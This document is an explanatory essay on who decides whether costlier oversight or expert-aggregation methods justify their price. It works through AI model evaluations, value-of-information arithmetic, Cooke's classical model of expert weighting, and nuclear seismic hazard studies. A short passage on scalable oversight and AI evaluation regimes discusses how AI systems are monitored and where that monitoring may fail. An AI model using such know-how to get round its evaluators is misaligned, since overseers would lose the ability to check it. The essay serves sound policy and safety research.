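# Who decides when a costlier oversight or aggregation method is worth an uncertain gain

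## What the choice involves and how to price it

An oversight method is any procedure for checking what an AI system does or can do. People may grade its answers, another AI system may grade them, or specialists may test whether it could help somebody build a weapon. An aggregation method is a rule for turning several judgments into one, such as taking a simple average. For both, an organisation usually has a cheap default, which it uses unless somebody decides otherwise, and the alternative takes extra money, staff, computing power or months of waiting. *PentestJudge* (2025) had AI models grade records of automated attempts to break into computer systems. One small model cost $0.82 a record, while a human specialist at $120 an hour cost 115 times as much. The model matched the specialists' verdicts fairly well, with a score of 0.74 where 1 is perfect. Whether the human is worth the extra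 money depends on how much harm a wrong grade would do, and to whom.

OpenAI faces this choice when it prepares a new model for release. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, requires "scalable evaluations" of every model that might plausibly reach a danger level. These are automated tests with warning scores set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reads the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the danger level, or ask for a "deep dive": attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, outside consultations, and laboratory studies. The automated tests come first partly because of the release schedule. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and testing has to keep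 up.

Suppose the deep dive is a panel of outside experts who spend some weeks on the model. They may notice a danger that the automated test misses, or they may do no better than the test. The Safety Advisory Group has to decide whether to ask for the panel before it knows which.

### Who chooses, who pays, who bears the error, who can check

The people who make and pay for a developer's decision are not the only ones who live with the result. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The company pays for its own testing. If a test wrongly flags a safe model, the developer spends money on unnecessary safeguards and its customers wait. Much of the harm from missing a dangerous model falls on people who had no part in the choice, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers somebody attacks with the model's help.

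Outsiders can do little to check the choice afterwards unless the developer gives them access. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 specialists where independence was also a concern. Participants warned that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. Some wanted developers to produce the basic risk estimates and outsiders to challenge those estimates with their own information. Developers would then still bear much of the cost, but they would no longer be the only ones checking.

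### Expert panels and the difficulty of validating them

The panel in the example would be doing expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability judgments from experts when data are lacking. One common form is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert writes down an estimate with reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months and that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

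Somebody then has to combine the answers, which is the aggregation step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) used the median of the experts' first estimates, so that one extreme answer could not skew the result. Other procedures give more weight to experts who have done well on questions with known answers.

Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a calibrated panel gives each of a hundred events a 20% chance, about twenty should occur. Validation means testing a method on cases with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz did this for a cheap substitute, a panel of five experts simulated by an AI model. From published results on how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks, they hid one result at a time and had the simulated experts estimate it from the rest. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both now superseded, the estimates were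 off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other agents. The simulated experts were much worse at judging their own uncertainty, since the ranges they gave contained the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

That exercise was possible because somebody had already measured the success rates. No such measurement exists for the chance that a model will enable a catastrophic attack. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out that an insurer can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. A panel's good record on hacking tasks is some evidence for its judgment about catastrophe, but it is hard to say how much.

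Sometimes the checkers also know less than the system they are checking. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker judges, human or AI, supervise more capable systems, for instance by having two AI systems debate in front of the judge. (They are different from OpenAI's "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests that it can run often.) *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that such techniques might not extend to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading laboratory using these protocols in production. A developer that pays for them now does so before anyone has measured their benefit in the setting where it would matter.

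### What a test is worth before anyone runs it

Decision theory can put a price on an uncertain test. *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment*, a study of spending on the Great Barrier Reef, traces the method to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer at Harvard in 1961. They measured the value of information by how much it raises expected utility, where utility is a number for how good the decision maker considers an outcome. Later in the 1960s, Ronald Howard measured it by the most that a decision maker should pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* shows that the two measures can disagree, using an example in which two departments of one organisation, with the same aversion to risk, each face a gamble. Learning how the first department's gamble will turn out adds more expected utility, but learning the outcome of the second's is worth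 a higher price. The conflict disappears if the organisation is risk-neutral, meaning that it considers a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 million dollars exactly as bad as a certain loss of 1 million.

On either measure, information has value only if some possible result would change the decision. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a transport policy that an authority will adopt if it expects the policy to prevent more than 500 strokes a year. The current estimate is 375, with a plausible range of roughly 120 to 800, so the authority does not adopt the policy. A study that raised the estimate to 450 would be informative, but it would have no value for this decision because the policy would still not be adopted. Before the study is run, its value comes entirely from the chance that it will raise the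 estimate above 500.

To price a study, one first works out the best expected outcome on present knowledge. Then one goes through the results the study might produce, finds the best action after each, and averages the outcomes by how likely each result is. The improvement is the expected value of sample information:

EVSI = E_Z[max_a E(NB_a | Z)] − max_a E(NB_a)

Here *a* is an action, NB_a is its net benefit, Z is the study's result, and E is a probability-weighted average. The study is worth buying if this figure exceeds the study's cost. However, the figure is what a signal could save if the decision maker used it optimally (*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026), so a committee that ignores its expert panel gains nothing from paying for it.

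### A worked example with invented figures

This example uses invented figures and assumes everyone is risk-neutral. A model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes $100 million in harm. Safeguards cost $4 million and prevent all of that harm. The automated test catches 60% of dangerous models and the panel perhaps 80%, and both wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. The developer adds safeguards to a model if the test flags it and otherwise releases it without them.

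Since false alarms are equally common with both methods, the panel earns its extra cost only on dangerous models that it catches and the automated test would have missed. Those are 20% of the dangerous 5%, or one model in a hundred. In each such case society avoids 100 million in harm and spends 4 million on safeguards:

0.05 × 0.2 × (100 − 4) = 0.96 million dollars

This assumes the panel is better. If there is only an even chance that it is, and otherwise it catches the same 60% as the automated test, the expected gain is 0.48 million.

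Suppose the developer bears only 30 million of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, and other people bear the rest. The developer's gain from the panel is 0.05 × 0.2 × (30 − 4) = 0.26 million if the panel is certainly better, and 0.13 million if there is a 50% chance that it is better. The table gives the full comparison in millions of dollars, excluding the price of either test.

| | Society | Developer |
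|---|---|---|
| Harm borne if a dangerous model goes out unguarded | 100 | 30 |
| Lowest expected loss with no test | 4.00 (always add safeguards) | 1.50 (never add them) |
| Expected loss with the automated test | 2.50 | 1.10 |
| Expected loss with a panel that catches 80% | 1.54 | 0.84 |
| Gain from the panel if it is certainly better | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Gain from the panel on even odds | 0.48 | 0.13 |

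If the panel costs 0.3 million more than the automated test, it is worth buying for society but not for the developer. More evidence in the panel's favour would not change the developer's decision, because even a developer certain that the panel was better would be paying 0.3 million for a gain of 0.26 million. A careful and honest developer could still refuse, because it does the same calculation as society with a smaller figure for the harm. At even odds that the panel is better, the developer would agree if somebody else paid more than 0.17 million of the extra cost, or if it had to answer for more than 64 million of the harm.

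### Paying to find out whether the panel is better

A study comparing the two methods could replace guesses about the panel, but it also costs money, and somebody has to decide whether it is worth it. The economist Conlisk described the general problem in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). Thinking about the original decision, P, takes effort, so there is a second problem, F(P), of how much effort to put into it. Solving F(P) also takes effort, which creates a third problem, and so on without end. In the example, P is whether to add safeguards, F(P) is which test to buy, and the third problem is whether to pay for the comparison. Conlisk quotes Leif Johansen's conclusion from 1977: "At some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds."

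*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) gives a formal answer to the regress. It extends the regress through infinitely many levels and shows that the result, properly interpreted, is a model of how a person perceives all the available options, including every way of refining those perceptions. In that model, the person must choose whichever option seems best. Economists can therefore consistently assume that people with limited reasoning powers use the "optimal" decision procedure. This doesn't help a safety committee much, because it still has only its impression of the panel to go on. Conlisk advises economists to model P and F(P) and, at least at first, set aside the higher problems.

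If the panel has an even chance of being better, society should buy it, for an average gain of 0.18 million dollars after the surcharge. If a perfect study came first, society would buy the panel only if it proved better. That gives an even chance of gaining 0.66 million, or 0.33 million on average. The study is worth the difference, 0.15 million per release, so one costing a million dollars would pay for itself over seven releases. It is worth nothing to the developer, who would decline the panel whatever the study found, so the party best placed to run the study may have no financial reason to do it.

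The study would also be very hard to carry out. By the usual statistical formula, an evaluator would need about 80 dangerous models for each method to have a four-in-five chance of telling a 60% detection rate from an 80% one. No developer has that many. Jackson, Raman and colleagues suggest validating parts of a risk estimate instead, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps novice hackers. Such trials can correct one number in the estimate, but for now whoever chooses between the panel and the automated test still won't know which is better.

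### Where the calculation gives out

These results depend heavily on the assumed 5% chance of danger. If the chance is 1%, the panel's gain to society on even odds falls below 0.1 million, and a surcharge of 0.3 million is not worth paying. If it is 10%, the automated test becomes worthless to society, which would add safeguards whatever the test showed. Nearly 5% of the models it cleared would still be dangerous, and the expected harm from releasing a cleared model without safeguards, about 4.7 million, exceeds the cost of adding them. For a real model, nobody can say with much confidence whether 1%, 5% or 10% is nearest. Jackson, Raman and colleagues warn that where data are thin, conclusions can shift a great deal as the inputs move within plausible limits.

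The size of the harm and the cost of delay are also open to dispute. A developer that loses $100,000 for each month of waiting loses $300,000 during a three-month panel, before paying any experts, and a leading laboratory would surely lose far more. Who should count this loss is also contested. A delay that reduces the developer's sales may do society little harm, or it may hold back a model that would have helped defenders find security flaws.

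When the possible harm is rare but catastrophic, testing can lose its value. If the harm in the example rises from 100 million to 1 billion, a model that the better panel has cleared still has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. Its expected harm is then nearly 12 million, while safeguards cost 4 million. It makes sense to add the safeguards whatever the tests show, so neither test is worth anything for that decision. I think this is as good a case for precaution as the arithmetic can supply, because once the possible harm passes about 350 million, no result from either test would justify leaving the safeguards off.

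OpenAI acted on similar reasoning in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that automated results and expert assessments of an upcoming model, Astra, could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the higher of its two danger levels. Without waiting to establish that Astra had this ability, OpenAI tightened security and paused whatever internal work with the model did not yet meet the stricter requirements. An analyst can reason this way without trustworthy probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's hierarchy of methods. The lowest level only identifies the worst case, while the highest shows the probability of each level of harm and how confident the analyst is in those probabilities. But precaution also has a cost. With the original figures, safeguards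 on every model cost society 4 million a release, compared with 1.54 million plus the price of testing with the better panel.

The case for fixed rules rests on a different weakness, that whoever does the calculation can pick the inputs. A developer that wants to release a model can enter 1% where a critic would enter 5%, and the critic cannot prove the lower figure wrong. A rule is harder to manipulate if it is adopted before anybody knows which model it will affect. OpenAI's framework requires the company to have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the "High" level in biology, and to halt further development at "Critical" until it has specified adequate ones. This still leaves some discretion, because the advisory group uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached the level.

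A rule can also fix the order of testing. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that regulators start with cheap tests and require costlier ones only if the first results are unclear or worrying. This works if the cheap tests rarely clear a dangerous model. The automated test in the example clears 40% of them, and the panel would never see those. Mougan and colleagues ask that a model fail the easy tasks "convincingly and unambiguously" before testing stops. That is the right condition, but somebody has to judge when a model has met it. EU law obliges the regulator both to avoid excessive burdens and to take precautions, and the paper offers no formula for balancing the two. The choice between a cheaper and a more informative test remains, in its words, a "scientifically grounded normative judgment".

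*Correction to the paragraph on rare catastrophes: its last sentence should begin "This is as firm a ground for precaution as the arithmetic can supply".*

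## Calibrated expert panels against simple averages

The default way to combine a panel's answers is to weight the experts equally. The best-known alternative is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. It tests the experts on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, and gives more weight to those who do well. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, count more than a hundred panels that have used it, in fields from volcanology to investment banking. Unlike equal weighting, it requires someone to write the seed questions, extra time for the experts to answer them, and an analyst who understands the scoring.

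### How the scoring works

Ocean-going ships have brought invasive species into North America's Great Lakes since the St. Lawrence Seaway opened. In one study that Colson and Cooke describe, researchers wanted to know what the damage costs. They could not observe the lakes as they would be without the ships, so they asked nine experts 41 target questions, such as how much fish commercial crews would have landed in 2006 if the Seaway had never opened. They also asked 13 seed questions about actual figures for 2006, which US government agencies had not yet published.

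In Cooke's method, experts usually answer each question by giving their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the first number, a 50% chance of falling below the second (the median), and a 95% chance of falling below the third. The first and third numbers enclose the expert's 90% range. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers to many questions should fall into the four intervals in roughly those proportions.

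The calibration score measures how well they do. Let N be the number of seed questions and s the shares of true answers that fell into each interval. The analyst calculates

2N · I(s, p) = 2N · Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k)

This statistic is zero when the shares match p exactly, and it grows as they move away from it. The calibration score is its p-value, the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would do at least this badly by luck. Analysts calculate it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

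Two hypothetical experts each answer ten seed questions. For the first, the true answers fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 times into the four intervals, which gives a statistic of about 1.5 and a calibration score of about 0.68. For the second, they fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 times. Six of the ten true answers therefore lie outside the second expert's 90% ranges, where a calibrated expert would expect one. The statistic is about 15 and the score about 0.002.

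An expert could do well on this score by giving very wide ranges, which would be of little use to anybody. The information score therefore rewards narrow ones:

Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k)

Here r_k is the fraction of the scale that interval k covers, and the scale normally extends slightly beyond the experts' most extreme values. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, calculate the information score for a question about a percentage. Quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 give a score of 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 give 1.14. The analyst averages the score over all the seed questions.

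An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst tries several cut-offs, scores each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were one more expert, and keeps the cut-off whose combination scores best. Information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three and calibration scores by factors of thousands, so narrow ranges cannot make up for bad calibration. If the first expert in the example has an information score of 0.55 and the second 1.22, the second gets about 0.6% of the weight before any cut-off, and nothing if the cut-off is above 0.002.

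Cooke's method and equal weighting can give very different answers. Suppose one expert gives a 90% range of 30 to 70 with a median of 50, and a second gives 75 to 95 with a median of 85. Averaging their probability distributions equally gives a 90% range of about 31 to 94 and a median of 71, which falls in the gap between the two experts' ranges. Cooke's method here returns the first expert's range. This narrower range is much more useful if the true value is 55, but if it is 85, only the equal-weight range contains it.

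In the Great Lakes study, the nine experts' calibration scores ranged from about two in a billion to 0.45. Cooke's method gave all the weight to two of them. Those two experts' combined judgments scored 0.93 on calibration, compared with 0.04 for equal weighting. The median damage estimates were similar under both methods, but the equal-weight ranges were 34% wider on average.

### Most experts do badly, but their average does not

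Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 such studies, all contracted by clients between 2006 and March 2015. Each had 4 to 21 experts and usually about ten seed questions. The 320 experts were established specialists answering questions from their own fields, but only 87 had a calibration score above 0.05. Below that threshold, statisticians conventionally reject the claim that an expert's probabilities were right. About a third of the experts scored less than 0.0001.

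Earlier research that Colson and Cooke summarise suggests that an organiser cannot identify good experts without testing them. When experts rate one another, the ratings follow years of experience and publication records but not performance on questions with known answers. Weighting experts by their scientific citations can also produce badly calibrated combined judgements.

Equal weighting does far better than these individual scores might suggest. Its lowest calibration score across the 33 studies was 0.04. When overconfident experts disagree, averaging their distributions produces a wide range that often contains the truth even if most of the individual ranges do not. Equal weighting, the default, therefore already corrects much of the experts' overconfidence, though by giving vaguer answers.

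Cooke's method still outperformed equal weighting on the seed questions. On the product of calibration and information, it scored higher in 31 of the 33 studies by the 2018 count, and in all but one according to Colson and Cooke (2017) in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. On calibration alone, it scored higher in 26. Hanea and Nane looked at 63 studies with at least ten seed questions and treated small differences in calibration as ties. Cooke's method was clearly better calibrated in 51%, tied in 41% and worse in 8%.

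All of these comparisons are in-sample, meaning that analysts used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. Cooke's method should outperform the simple average on those questions, because the analyst picks the cut-off that scores best on them.

### Clemen's objection

Researchers can rarely solve this problem by waiting for the true answers to the target questions, because clients hire experts for questions that nobody can otherwise answer. They later obtained true values for the targets in only two of 45 earlier studies, and in none of the 33. Instead, they have had to hold back some seed questions, set the weights using the rest, and test the result on those held back.

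In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen tested Cooke's method out of sample by removing one seed question at a time. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) reports that in his test the method gave more informative answers than equal weighting but less well calibrated ones, although it had been better calibrated in-sample.

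Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. The second expert in the earlier example shows why. This expert's calibration score rises from 0.002 to about 0.008 when the removed question is one on which the truth fell below their range, and drops below 0.001 when the truth fell inside it. The expert's score is therefore more than ten times as high when they are tested on a question they got wrong as when they are tested on one they got right. With only ten questions this distortion is serious, and the objection to Clemen's procedure seems fair.

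Later tests held back a fifth of the seed questions. With ten questions, the analyst sets the weights on eight, tests them on the other two, and averages the results over all 45 possible splits. In 2017 Colson and Cooke reported that performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights scored higher in 42 of the studies, and their combined score was typically 1.63 times that of equal weights.

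Performance weights scored lower than equal weights on the calibration half of that score, however. Their average calibration on the held-out questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights, and a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. The gain came from the information half, which was about double that of equal weighting in the 33 studies. Doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range.

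Cooke's larger tests support Clemen's finding that precision improves at the expense of calibration, but they show a much smaller loss of calibration than gain in precision. Whether that is a good trade depends on the decision. A company comparing two investments may welcome a range half as wide. A coastal authority that sets the height of a sea wall by the 95% quantile has more to fear from a range that is too narrow. Two held-out questions are a weak test for that, because an overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time would still get both right about half the time.

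To answer the doubters further, Cooke and colleagues tested whether experts differ only by luck. If they do, it should make no difference who gave which answer. For each of the 49 studies, they shuffled the answers to each seed question among the panel's members a thousand times. If only luck were involved, the real panel's average calibration score would have exceeded the median of the shuffled panels in about half the studies. It did so in 42 of the 49. This is strong evidence that some experts are persistently better than others, at least across one set of seed questions.

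Cross-validation is weaker evidence that any one study has found the right experts. For a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, which had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights from every possible group of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them received all the weight in some cases and none in others, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests validate the method in general but not a particular combination of experts.

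### A free improvement to the simple average

Equal weighting can mean averaging the experts' best guesses, as many organisers do, or asking each expert for quantiles, averaging the distributions, and taking the median. The first method is much worse. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, because a few very high guesses pulled it up, while the median of the averaged distributions was close to 200.

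Across 570 predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging experts' medians typically produced 1.65 times the error of Cooke's performance weighting and 1.46 times the error of averaging experts' distributions with equal weights. These ratios imply that averaging distributions with equal weights produced errors only about 13% larger than performance weighting. Most of the improvement in single estimates came from asking experts for ranges and combining them correctly, which doesn't require seed questions.

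Averaging the experts' quantiles is also risky when the range matters. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a range that neither expert considers likely. Colson and Cooke found that quantile averages had a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies. An organisation can avoid averaging quantiles even if it cannot afford seed questions.

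### How much ten questions can show

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who study expert judgment, argued in 2015 that ten seed questions are too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated. By their calculation, as Williams and colleagues report it, detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments, which is more than any panel could complete.

The scoring gives some support to this. With ten questions, the best possible score is only 0.83, because ten true answers cannot divide exactly in the proportions 5, 45, 45 and 5%. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who give identical 90% ranges and differ only in four of their medians. One scores 0.83 and the other 0.39, although the second expert's four medians are exactly right. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts should not read much into differences between good scores, and recommend at least 15 seed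 questions for a panel that has up to 35 target questions and at least a day to answer them.

Ten seed questions are enough to distinguish a score of 0.68 from one of 0.002, so Bolger and Rowe's argument does not count against using seed questions to remove the worst experts. It is a much stronger objection to using the scores as weights, which Cooke's method also does. An expert who scores 0.83 gets about twice the weight of one who scores 0.39.

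Williams and colleagues ran into a related difficulty when they elicited judgments for a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease. Their three experts answered ten seed questions, six in percentages and four as a number of patients out of 100,000. One expert did badly on those four and received no weight. Without those questions, that expert would have received 45%, the largest weight of the three. The other two later brought this expert closer to their view in discussion, so the problem may have been an unfamiliar scale rather than a lack of knowledge.

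The same study compared both kinds of weighting with the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, in which a facilitator helps the experts agree on a single distribution. On held-out seed questions, Cooke's method had the most accurate medians. On two measures of the whole distribution, it scored nearly the same as equal weighting, and the Sheffield discussions did better than both. This was one very small panel, and the test removed one question at a time, which is the procedure Cooke objects to. Still, an organiser with money to spend on aggregation could buy a facilitated discussion instead of seed questions.

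*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, October 2026) used simulations to examine the choice of cut-off. Each simulated panel had eight experts and 20 seed questions, and was tested on 40 new questions. With un-optimized weights, where every expert keeps a weight in proportion to their score, the average error was 13 to 19% lower than with equal weights. With the optimized cut-off, it was between about 6% lower and 1% higher than with equal weights. Optimizing put nearly all the weight on one or two experts, which lost most of the benefit of having a panel.

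This does not fit easily with the real studies, where performance weights had their largest advantage over equal weights when a single expert received all the weight. In those cases the combined score on held-out questions was typically 2.0 times that of equal weights, and 1.4 times otherwise. Different scoring methods may partly explain the conflict. Cooke and colleagues used the combined score, which strongly rewards narrow ranges, whereas Calleo used a standard penalty for the distance between the stated quantiles and the truth. The simulated experts were also exactly as good on new questions as on the seed questions, which real experts may not be. Until somebody applies both scoring methods to the same real studies, a client who has already paid for seed questions would do well to ask for both sets of weights, since the second set costs almost nothing.

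Calleo also found that a set of seed questions can carry less information than their number suggests. In three real studies on political violence, terrorism and oil, the organisers had asked about the same kinds of quantity in several regions and periods. A single surprise, such as a worldwide rise in violence, could make an expert wrong on many questions at once. By the main estimates, 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Repeating a question for another region is an easy way to lengthen the test, but it adds less information than a new question would.

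### What the seed questions add to the bill

Expert elicitation is expensive with or without calibration. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) puts the cost of the agency's own past studies at between $200,000 and $2 million. Outside estimates for studies with face-to-face interviews ran from $100,000 to $1 million. The agency allows two months to define the problem, two to six to break it into questions, two to identify the expertise required, three to five to hire a contractor, and two to five to recruit and vet the experts. Done one after another, these steps would take 11 to 20 months before the first interview, though some can overlap.

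Most of this cost would remain if the panel used equal weighting instead of Cooke's method, because a properly run panel needs the same experts, interviews and target questions either way. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that a study without seed questions would be quicker and cheaper, but they do not say by how much.

The extra work begins with finding the seed questions. These have to resemble the targets, because experts are no better than other people at guessing trivia such as the population of Venice, and those guesses do not predict how well they judge matters in their own field. In *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) used seed questions to weight eight experts on the American steel industry. They suggest asking what fraction of US pig iron Indiana consumed in a certain period. The experts must not know the answers,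 so the best sources are forthcoming reports or unpublished data. Hanea and Nane advise having one or two specialists help write and test the questions. Those specialists cannot then join the panel, which is a loss in a field with few of them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten experts, paid $300 an hour, spend ten minutes on each of 15 seed questions. That costs $7,500. If an analyst and a specialist each spend three 40-hour weeks finding and testing the questions, at $150 an hour, they add $36,000. The total of $43,500 is about a fifth of the cost of the cheapest study in the EPA's range and 2% of the cost of the most expensive. Cooke and colleagues consider money a smaller obstacle than finding an analyst who can explain the scoring to the client, because a client who cannot explain it to their own superiors is unlikely to adopt it. It may also be awkward to tell seven of nine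 eminent scientists that their answers received no weight.

### Who decides that a question deserves a panel

At the EPA, project managers and senior managers define the problem, and a contractor often selects and interviews the experts. If the contractor controls the whole process, the federal law that opens advisory committees to public scrutiny does not apply. The agency pays for the process, but a bad estimate affects the people who breathe the air and the companies that must comply with the rules.

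The task force's criteria for using an expert panel are close to a value-of-information test in ordinary words. They favour a panel when a problem is more technical than political, when adequate data will not arrive in time, or when good evidence conflicts. Suitable experts and enough money for a defensible study must also be available. The criteria count against a panel when the answer is not critical to the decision, when the cost is out of proportion to the answer's value for that decision, when a cheaper method would be acceptable, or when the people affected would not regard the result as legitimate. EPA staff wrote the criteria as the task force's opinion, not as official policy, so the managers of each project decide whether to use a panel. The task force warns those managers against saving money by dropping the steps that control bias, since the study may then lose its advantage over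 cheaper methods.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) grades the effort more explicitly. In its 2014 guidance, which covers Cooke's method, the Sheffield framework and the Delphi method, EFSA suggests that assessors first make rough estimates of every uncertain quantity, then keep formal elicitation for the few that affect the result most. In 2018 it added guidance on a simplified, semi-formal procedure for cases where a full one would take too much time or money.

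### When the gain is worth the burden

Seed questions look like a reasonable purchase for a client who has already decided to pay for a panel. They add between 2 and 20% to the bill on the invented figures above, and in the 49 studies they usually gave much narrower ranges with a modest loss of calibration. They also let the client see whether anyone on the panel is well calibrated, which equal weighting alone would not show. About a fifth of the 33 studies had no well-calibrated expert.

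The case is much weaker if the client wants only a single best estimate, because properly averaged distributions already provide most of that gain. It also fails if a narrower range wouldn't change the decision. In the Great Lakes study, the researchers estimated that preventing further invasions would avoid $1.45 billion of losses over 50 years, only $40 million more than the $1.41 billion the Seaway would save in transport costs. Yet the experts' median estimate of the damage to sport fishing alone was $106 million a year, with a 5% chance of damage above $800 million. Equal weighting would have made the ranges a third wider, but even the narrower ranges were too wide to determine whether to close the Seaway.

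Hanea and Nane say the decisive test would be to feed both combinations into real decision problems and see whether the decisions differ, but they do not think this is possible at present. Most of the existing evidence also comes from Cooke and his collaborators. They have published the data, so others can check the scores, but nobody can yet tell whether the clients made better decisions.

For a panel on the dangers of an AI model, the seed questions could be about the results of hacking tests that a laboratory has run but not yet published, much as the Great Lakes experts estimated unpublished fishing figures. But if the target question is how likely a catastrophic attack is, a safety committee might give nearly all the weight to the expert who is best at predicting test results.

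The client also has to commission the seed questions before knowing whether they will matter. If the experts agree, every set of weights gives nearly the same answer. A rough first round of estimates, of the kind EFSA suggests, would show how far apart the experts are before anyone spends three weeks writing the questions.

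## How the sponsor sets the level of effort in nuclear earthquake studies

The owner of a nuclear plant needs to know how often the ground beneath it might shake hard enough to damage the reactor. Strong earthquakes are too rare at any one site for records to show this, so the owner commissions a probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), which depends heavily on expert judgment. As sponsor, the owner chooses one of the four levels of effort that American regulators recognise. The lowest needs about six people, while studies at the highest have involved more than twenty experts over four years.

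### Two studies that disagreed

In the 1980s the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory each used experts to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States, but they reached different results for the same plants. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009) report in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* that the results differed because the two organisations questioned their experts and combined the answers in different ways.

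The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and EPRI then paid for the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend how future studies should use experts. The committee deliberated for four years and published its guidelines in 1997.

A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) has two main parts. The first describes where earthquakes occur near the site, how often, and how large they are. The second describes how strongly each earthquake would shake the site. Specialists have rival models of both, so the team arranges the models as branches of a "logic tree", gives each branch a weight, and calculates the hazard along every path. This produces a range of estimates of how many times a year the shaking will exceed a given strength.

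Conventional expert elicitation keeps the experts independent, whereas SSHAC wanted them to challenge each other's models and then set aside their own favourites. The logic tree should cover all the interpretations that specialists can defend, with a best estimate, a spread around it and outer limits. Hanks and colleagues remark that quite a few earth scientists have made their reputations on "I am right, and you are wrong", and that such people make good advocates for one model but often fail as impartial judges of several.

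### What each level involves

The NRC set out the current rules in its 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*. All levels have the same goal and require defined roles, a review of existing data and models, written reasons for each choice, and independent reviewers who follow the work from the start. They differ in how many people take part and how much those people interact. The table combines the NRC's descriptions with typical durations from *A streamlined approach for the seismic hazard assessment*, Aldama-Bustos, Tromans and colleagues' account of a British study.

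| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the model | About two people | A small team | Five or more people on each part | Five to ten experts, or four to six small teams, on each part |
| Contact with outside experts | Little or none | Individual interviews | Debate at workshops | Debate at workshops |
| Required workshops | None | None | Three | At least three |
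| Reviewers | About two | Two or more | Four to seven | Four to seven |
| Typical duration | Shortest | 6 to 12 months | 30 months or more | As long as Level 3, or longer |

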